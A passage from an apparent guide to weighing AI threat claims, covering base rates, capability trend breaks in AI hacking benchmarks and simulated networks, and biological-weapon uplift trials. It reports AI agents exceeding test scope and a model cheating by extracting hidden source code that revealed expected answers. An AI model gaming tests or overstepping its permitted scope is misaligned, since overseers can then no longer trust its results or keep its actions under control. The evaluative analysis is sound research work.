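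METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has the same weakness. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Anthropic may simply write more down. METR cannot rule out that worse incidents went unreported. An outside tester's count is better in this respect, because the tester looks at every run, whatever the developer would prefer to publish. In one AISI evaluation that began in July, agents went beyond the scope of the test 19 times, twice with an OpenAI model and otherwise with another laboratory's, according to OpenAI. (That this total matches OpenAI's 19 published cases is a coincidence.)

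### Scoring the warnings

The table scores each warning by whether the event it described has happened. "Not so far" covers predictions that could still come true and those whose predicted time has passed.

| Warning | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying programs will spread through shared computers (Cohen, 1984) | Morris worm, 1988 | On time |
| Cyberwar is coming (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993) | States hack alongside ordinary warfare, with modest results | In another form |
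| SATAN will arm novice intruders everywhere (newspapers, 1995) | No surge in 1995; attack kits for novices spread over the next decade | Late |
| An electronic Pearl Harbor will paralyse the United States (officials, from 1991) | No such attack | Not so far |
| Terrorists will kill by hacking (officials, 1990s) | No confirmed case | Not so far |
| A worm will cross the internet in minutes (Weaver, 2001) | Slammer, 2003 | On time |
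| Attackers will exploit unpatched Windows machines (Microsoft and NHS Digital, 2017) | WannaCry, weeks later | On time |
| AI agents will act against instructions (tests, 2025) | Disclosures of 2026 | On time, motive disputed |

Some of these scores are generous. The newspapers expected trouble from one program, SATAN, in one spring, and a strict judge would score that warning "not so far". Almost any warning about computers comes true eventually if read loosely enough, so the same standard has to apply to the new claim and the old ones.

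The base rate for an invented claim, that AI agents will paralyse the United States before the end of 2028, depends on which past cases are counted. Four of the eight warnings came true on time, which gives 50% with Laplace's correction. With the same correction, the five that named a mechanism give 71%, because four came true on time, and the three about war, terrorism or national paralysis give 20%, because none did. About 35 years have also passed since 1991 without such an attack, so applying the same rule to years gives 1 in 37 for the next year and about 5% for the next two.

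The choice of reference class alone changes the base rate from 5% to 71%, before any new evidence. Matching the class to the claim resolves the discrepancy. This claim predicts an outcome for a whole country by a deadline, so counting years fits best. Counting years also avoids treating four officials repeating one warning as four cases. The 71% rate applies to claims such as "criminals will use AI to exploit this particular flaw". Where two classes fit about equally well, the base rate is best given as a range.

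### How often technology jumps

Those classes cover harm, but a claim that AI has made a leap in capability needs a different one. The best available comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts (2015), a page the project updated until 2021, describes its search for discontinuities in the history of technology. The researchers wanted a baseline for how likely AI was to make such a jump, which they could then adjust using evidence about AI itself.

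AI Impacts' researchers measured a jump by how many extra years the earlier trend would have needed to get as far. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if one of them judged it a clear break from a well-established trend.

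*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump.

A claim about a new AI model concerns a single data point, and on average only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. Even in trends that had at least one such jump, the figure was 4.9%. The 32% that people tend to quote is the wrong number for judging a new model because it covers the whole recorded history of a trend, which in some cases runs for centuries.

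The result also depends heavily on what the researchers measured and how they assumed earlier progress was growing. They estimate that the 1858 telegraph cable was a 2,085-year jump in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a jump of some 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, though not clearly in energy per dollar. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had already been accelerating. Penicillin produced no jump in any of the syphilis measures they examined.

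Counting less certain cases, 11 of 16 trends in single product features, such as the size of a ship, had large jumps, while none of the six trends in a product's overall performance did. Judging by these trends, a large jump is more likely in one narrow AI skill than in how much an attacker can achieve overall.

The sample was not random. Discover reported that the researchers collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of abrupt graphs and offering bounties of $50 to $500 for good examples. They had not investigated, or had not finished investigating, about fifty of these. AI Impacts says the collection is biased towards jumps and calls its frequencies a "loose upper bound". Grace expected more work to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

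A second problem with applying the study to AI is that it counted a jump only if it was at least ten years ahead of the trend. That threshold suits ships and bridges, but AI changes every few months, and a model two years ahead of the trend would be a great shock. The two AI trends in the collection, chess programs and image recognition, had no ten-year jump. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a real jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

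### Updating on new evidence

Once a base rate is written down, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much new evidence should change it. The updated odds are the base rate, expressed as odds, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a company announces that its model can break into well-defended networks unaided, and the reader puts the base rate for such claims at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The company would issue a press release 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false, so the press release is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. An independent laboratory then tests the model, and it passes. The model would pass such a test 80% of the time if the claim were true and 8% if it were false, so a pass is ten times as likely if the claim is true.

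| Step | Multiply by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Press release | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| Independent test | 10 | 15 to 9 | 63% |

Almost all of the large change in the estimate comes from the test, not the press release. The base rate still affects the result. After the same evidence, someone who had started at 2% would be at 23%, and someone who had started at 30% would be at 87%. If the two disagree, they can now see that the cause is their choice of reference class, not the test.

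The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Five news stories that repeat a press release add no new evidence, but a reader who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each story would go from 10% to 46%. Figures like the 80% for ransomware gain authority in roughly this way. The right multiplier also depends on the claim. The same laboratory test might justify a multiplier of only 1.5 for the claim that criminals are already using the model.

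### Where base rates mislead

Nobody has a complete list of past warnings, and the eight in the table are not a random sample, because somebody had a reason to remember each one. Specialists know Weaver's warning because Slammer proved him right, but other people must have predicted worms that never came. The SATAN quotations survive because a target of the criticism collected them. Sceptics still joke about the electronic Pearl Harbor, while thousands of correct security alerts are forgotten because they were routine. A longer list would have to include the alarms over election deepfakes and over GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019, and these would need the same careful reading. Warnings about biological weapons would add very few cases with a known outcome.

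Forgotten failures make warnings look more reliable than they are, while selective mockery makes them look less reliable. We can't tell which bias is stronger, so a base rate drawn from memory needs a wide margin of error. Forecasters who publish all their predictions in advance avoid this problem, but few people who issue threat warnings do that.

Before about 2025, every attack needed a person with the skill and patience to carry it out, and the 35 quiet years since 1991 partly reflect how scarce such people were. If AI agents remove that limit, the old record is a weaker guide to the next few years. But the people behind most of the failed warnings also believed that their time was different. A reader can allow for both points by starting from the old rate and treating the change as evidence, with a multiplier that has to be justified like any other. On the invented 2028 claim, someone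 who starts at 5% and thinks recent events are three times as likely in a world heading for such an attack as in one that is not would end up at about 14%.

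## Testing for a break from the trend

After setting a base rate, a reader can check whether the new system did better than the trend in earlier models' results would predict. Most flagship models beat every earlier model, so a new record isn't enough. The test is how far ahead of the trend the new model is, as in AI Impacts' study of past technologies, though AI moves so fast that testers count the gap in months instead of years. To measure the gap, a tester has to choose a metric, fit a line to earlier models' results, convert the new model's distance from that line into months, and estimate how uncertain that distance is.

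### Turning a score into months

Percentage scores make poor trend lines because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. A model that rises from 1% to 9% on a test has improved about as much, in one useful sense, as one that rises from 50% to 91%, because the odds of success have gone up roughly tenfold in both cases. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), plot odds instead in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a scale where 400 points stand for a tenfold rise in the odds.

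Other testers measure a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the time a human expert needs for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that with a fixed amount of computing it would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

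The doubling time converts a ratio of task lengths into months. Suppose the trend predicts that today's best model can finish 30-minute tasks, and the new model can finish 84-minute ones. Those tasks are 2.8 times as long as predicted, or about one and a half doublings. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the model is about seven months ahead of the trend. Conversely, a model that is *m* months ahead of a trend with doubling time *d* can finish tasks longer than predicted by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d*, which is 2.8 in this example.

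| Months ahead of the trend | Task length against prediction, doubling every 4.7 months | Task length against prediction, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 7 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 13 | 6.8 times | 3.1 times |

AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then revised it to 4.7 months three months later. The model with 84-minute tasks is seven months ahead of the newer trend and almost twelve months ahead of the older one. Starting the trend line earlier can therefore make a break look bigger. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that AI hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

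A tester can check how much the trend line depends on any one model by refitting it with each model left out in turn. When AISI did this, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so a seven-month gap would have ranged only from about six to seven and a half months. The choice of starting year affects the result far more.

Luck and selection also inflate gaps. Suppose chance alone would put one model in 20 as far above the trend line as the newest one. With a dozen major releases a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be that far above it, and people will write about that one.

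### Mythos Preview against the line

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Some sceptics replied that a rival model did about as well on the usual tests. The most thorough attempt to settle this from public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

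Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same spring, was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were very probably ahead of schedule. How far ahead is much less certain. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, Mythos Preview's interval runs from tasks 1.6 times as long as expected to tasks nearly seven times as long. (This only gives a feel for the size of the gap, since Epoch AI's index does not measure task length.)

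AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI called the challenge results "continued improvement" and the network results "significant improvement". The improvement therefore seems to have been larger in long attacks than in individual skills.

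AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, though, a difference at least as large as the one between three and six completions of The Last Ones would occur about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally good at it.

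AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend, but it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new and faster trend. It also could not say how many months ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was, because AISI's test tasks were too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

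Later results favour a faster trend. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump above an unchanged trend, progress at the old rate would not have matched it until about November. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR was testing by June, scored 27%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had by September. One benchmark can't establish a trend, but a score twice as high within about five months is hard to explain if Mythos Preview was a one-off.

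### Why some people saw no jump

Part of the disagreement came from a mix-up of versions. Some of the published scores belonged to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Epoch AI pointed out that people who called the two models equal weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing the early version. A claim about a model needs a date or version, especially now that AISI has seen the same model improve between two tests.

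Many of the benchmarks used for the comparison were also close to saturated. Two students who both get 98% on an easy exam may get very different scores on a hard one. The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn 898 known security flaws into working exploits, but its creators estimated that this is possible for only 60 to 70% of them. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which is 17% of the list but about 27% of what was probably possible.

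New benchmarks don't stay useful for long either. ExploitBench, another test of building exploits, clearly separated stronger models from weaker ones in May 2026, but GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on it. The same model scored 39% on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures. Readers who saw only one of these scores might conclude either that AI had mastered the skill or that the model was worse than its predecessors.

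Tests also differ in how many tries and how many tokens they allow. Epoch AI had to combine tests that give a model one try with tests that give it 8, 12 or 16 tries and count a success if any of them works. A model with a 10% chance per try scores 10% with one try, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16. A higher token limit also raises scores. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, so that it can compare models across years, but it allows 100 million in its simulated networks. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a low one hides some of the newest progress.

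Cheating by models is a newer complication. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so a single figure would have meant little. ExploitGym's scorers faced a milder version of the problem. Mythos Preview reached the goal in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it did so without using the flaw that the testers had set. Those cases rightly count as failures in a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but a real attack that succeeded in the same way would do just as much harm.

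### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic's claim covered two skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them, and the evidence for the two is very different. Exploiting a flaw means building something that takes advantage of it, which an attacker needs before the flaw does any harm.

The jump in the ability to exploit flaws was clear. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 now-repaired flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, full control of that software, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the standard setup, though one did so twice with a private setup. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 157 successes, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, a model from two months earlier.

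Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and had an interest in the result. However, academic researchers created both benchmarks (Anthropic's researchers contributed to ExploitGym), and the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts. The results are therefore much stronger evidence than an announcement.

A third test in the same paper gives a different impression. It measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. But Cheng and colleagues also estimated that the amount stolen had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that pace, a 75% lead equals about 17 days of progress. The test used only 12 contracts, so the lead and the doubling time are both imprecise. The same model can look far ahead on one measure and barely ahead on another,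 so a claim about a break should name the measure.

Nobody had an unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so people looked at how many flaws were being found. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The spike began when Mythos Preview appeared.

But a lot of money arrived at the same time. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and OpenAI had its own programme. May's figure is 3.6 times the baseline. A model 3.6 times as good at finding flaws could produce it, and so could an ordinary model doing several times as much searching. Telling which happened would require giving an older and a newer model the same code and the same budget, then comparing what they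 found.

The available comparisons fall short of that. AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, showed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but AISLE had first picked out the relevant code for them. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave older models the whole file and told them to look for vulnerabilities, and they missed both flaws Semgrep tested. That suggests Mythos Preview was better at searching, but two flaws are a small sample.

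Reports from Anthropic's partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of them. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. These partners got the model free, so they are not neutral, and most of them were searching harder for flaws than before.

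Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models already were too. It thought the new model had improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging how serious a flaw was. This fits the clear result on exploiting flaws, because a model that can build a working exploit can check whether the flaw it found is real. The improvement also saves human reviewers a lot of time, so it may matter a good deal in practice.

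### What happened at curl

The sceptics' favourite example was curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Few programs have had so many security reviews, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, reported Mythos Preview's findings, which Epoch AI counted as one low-severity flaw and four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

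Stenberg's project had stopped paying for reported flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. According to his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the "high quality chaos" that replaced them began around March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That supports the view that models were already good at finding flaws.

The May result has also looked less and less like a measure of how many flaws curl had left:

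| 2026 | What searchers found in curl |
|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview: one low-severity flaw |
| June | A record 18 recorded flaws in one release, after a wave of searching |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's scanner report nothing more to find |
| 25 August | AISLE's system sends 29 reports, and six become recorded flaws |
| October | About ten new reports a day, with 13 confirmed flaws waiting |
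| November | Anthropic's scanner sends 45 claimed flaws, and 41 point to real problems |

AISLE (2026) credits Stenberg's post with prompting the search that led to June's record. The short list of findings in May therefore meant that one model, with one setup, had stopped finding things, not that there was little left to find.

August's result has the same weakness in reverse. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents it as a victory over the big laboratories ("CVE" is the standard label for a publicly recorded flaw). AISLE has much more reason to publish a successful search than a failed one. Its system may well be better, but a single contest reported by the winner can't show by how much.

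By October the flow of reports had become hard to manage. In Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, a message to his mailing list, he described spending most of a week sorting through them. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he explained that he rejected the advice to ignore AI-written reports because they were typically accurate, though far too wordy.

November's batch came from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, noted that Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity and one as medium. He did not think Anthropic had said which model it used, so the batch can't count for or against Mythos Preview. He found mostly theoretical problems that no user had run into, and thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. The number of flaws found can therefore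 rise steeply while the average flaw matters less, and that number doesn't measure how many of the flaws attackers ever use.

### Zero Energy

AISI's early simulated networks could not support strong claims about hacking because they had no active defenders, few defensive tools and a planted route to the goal. Success on them showed that a model could take over a small, badly protected company once it was inside. AISI built a harder test, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route through a network that had no planted route and whose design security experts had reviewed.

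The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started with a computer on the network but no login details, and its only guidance was the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems.

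| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported. A failed prediction by the people who built the test is some evidence of a break. But Zero Energy was new and AISI had tried only three models on it, so there was no earlier trend to compare against, and the results can't be converted into a number of months.

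They may also exaggerate the size of the step between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because they count only complete successes. Irregular's graded tests of the same two models show a large improvement, though not one from nothing to everything. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the hardest category, "elite". In terms of odds, the improvement ranged from about 2.4 times to about 10 times. (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so either the groups are small or the labels don't match what AI finds difficult.)

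Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty, since twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The GPT-6 Astra result also covers only "runs that finished", so it matters how many stopped early and why. When two models both have perfect scores, speed and cost are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much.

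AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI attributes this change to stronger problem-solving, and it is probably right. But a model has less need for original research in a network with a planted route, so some of the change may come from the test.

AISI listed many caveats, and they do not all point in the same direction. Several made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one:

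- Nobody was watching. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- An error in the network's router gave the models an internal foothold that AISI had not intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside.

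Zero Energy shows what the models could do to a hardened interior that nobody was monitoring, but not that they can get through a hardened outer defence, because the router error let them skip it. The error is a flaw in the experiment, but a fairly realistic one, since real networks contain mistakes like it and this one went unnoticed through five months of work by specialists.

Other features of the test could have made the attack harder, or at least different. The network was small and had no connection to cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. The models worked without human guidance, and AISI thought they might do even better with it, or with more money or better supporting software. The test also didn't show how useful the models would be to a human attacker.

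The last caveat is that AISI disabled Astra's safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but a poor way to predict what ordinary users will do with it. With safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into giving disallowed hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most people would therefore get much less out of the model than AISI did, though it still fails to refuse about one such request in twelve.

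AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, one of the two ways to meet that threshold is to devise a new plan of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this. The main gap is that its targets are less hardened than those of a company with a competent security team, which would have better-protected machines and people who notice intruders.

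### How soon open models followed

Laboratories can restrict their own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a break from the trend also matters because others may copy it. The main concern is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because their makers can't withdraw them and users can often remove their safeguards. Testers can measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones much as they measure a lead over the trend. They find the older closed model that did about as well and count the months between the two releases.

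AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated networks. CAISI also judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI warned that the gap does not predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after Opus 4.6.

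The first hint of an answer came in July, when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released and planned to make open-weight within days. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. By then, four publicly released closed models had also finished it, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

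The lag is longer when measured by average progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so by this measure Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind. A headline about the first completion would have made open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were.

The gap was wider still in exploiting flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but its score came from partial progress, which the benchmark credits. It did not achieve full control on any of the 41 flaws, even though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The most capable models achieved full control on an average of 20. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. In July, Kimi K3 was furthest behind in exploiting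 flaws, the skill in which Mythos Preview had made its clearest jump.

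## Comparing with what people could already do

A model can be well ahead of the trend and still add little to a threat if the people who might misuse it could already do as much without it. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers give one group the AI system and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare the results. They should assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the more motivated or skilled people might end up with the AI.

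Without a comparison group, alarming evidence is easy to produce. A chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question can look frightening even if a search engine gives the same answer. High test scores are also weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with a model's help. For example, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but those experts already had the training that a novice lacks.

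The claim that chatbots help people make biological weapons is a good example for learning the method. Researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2023, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI tools could already supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years these tools would supply all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large attacks.

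This claim is easier to check than most threat claims because it names a mechanism, its window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and it includes a comparison with Google. But "substantial risk" is not a prediction, so the claim could be sound even if the threat never materializes.

Much of the public evidence at the time had no comparison group. In an MIT class exercise that year, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and got worrying answers, but no similar class spent an hour with a search engine.

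### Two trials on paper

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran an early comparison at RAND, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and listed Amodei's testimony among the concerns behind it. They formed twelve teams of three researchers, and each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult, in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Eight experts scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

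Attack plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. A gap at least that large would occur 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference. None of the plans was good enough for a real attack.

The teams differed so much from one another that the chatbots would have had to move the average by about a full point before the difference counted as statistically significant. Three extra teams suggest where the variation came from. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and they scored lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen, although both had a chatbot. A team of chatbot specialists scored highest, but the researchers credited its diligent reading of academic papers. (It also skipped a review stage that lowered everyone else's scores.)

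Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning an attack was beyond the abilities of the chatbots of summer 2023, but warned that they had not measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024) quotes a much blunter conclusion from the study's launch, that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", which a study of twelve teams cannot support.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a second, larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. They answered five written research questions, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

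Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI had made many comparisons, which required a stricter threshold for each one. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. The company summarized the results as "at most a mild uplift", which is fairer than "no effect".

### What "no significant difference" means

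By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is a trial's probability of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists.

Suppose researchers set a hard task for ten novices with the internet and ten with the internet and a chatbot, and the chatbot triples the chance of success from 10% to 30%. On average, one person in the first group and three in the second would succeed. But even if the chatbot made no difference, four successes would split at least that unevenly in its favour 29% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the chatbot helped. To reach statistical significance, the researchers would need a result like none against four, or one against six. Only 14% of such trials would produce a result that clear, and the other 86% would be reported as showing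 "no significant difference".

| People in each group | Success with internet only | Success with chatbot | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% | about 96% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | about 8% |

As the last row shows, a trial with 200 participants can be almost as uninformative as one with 20 if hardly anyone succeeds, because the number of successes matters more than the number of participants.

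A trial's power also determines how much a null result should change a reader's mind. Someone who thinks the chatbot is equally likely to triple success or do nothing should lower their probability that it triples success from 50% to about 46% after a null result from the smallest trial, but to about 4% after one from the trial in the middle row.

OpenAI added that conventional statistics guard against false alarms, but in a test for danger, missing a real effect may do far more harm. That is a good reason to report the range of effects that fit the data, but not to treat every statistically insignificant increase as real.

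### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic ran its own controlled trials in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contract workers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

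*Claude 4*, a technical primer that excerpts Anthropic's figures, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio is 2.53, and Anthropic had set 2.8 as its limit for acceptable risk. Taking the margins at face value, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 if the two scores were off in opposite directions. The trial is decent evidence that Claude helped, but it was too imprecise to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from 2.8.

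Anthropic's policy was to apply stricter protections unless it had determined a model was far enough below the danger threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer determine this for Opus 4, so it applied the protections. Most of its other tests gave little help. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two older Claude models each beat them on 18, and the virology test was already saturated.

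Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented its results as an update to RAND's, because models had improved so much since 2023. That improvement probably explains part of the difference in results, but RAND's chatbots, unlike Anthropic's, also kept refusing to answer.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is much weaker than showing that the models provided such help. Epoch AI judged that the AI laboratories' tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could build biological weapons with AI, mostly because the tests provided so little evidence either way, but it thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified.

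### Into the laboratory

Sceptics had long said that the hard part of turning a written plan into a weapon was the laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with fairly basic tasks and saw no uplift. The group with only the internet did surprisingly well. The trial had only eight participants, so it was weak evidence.

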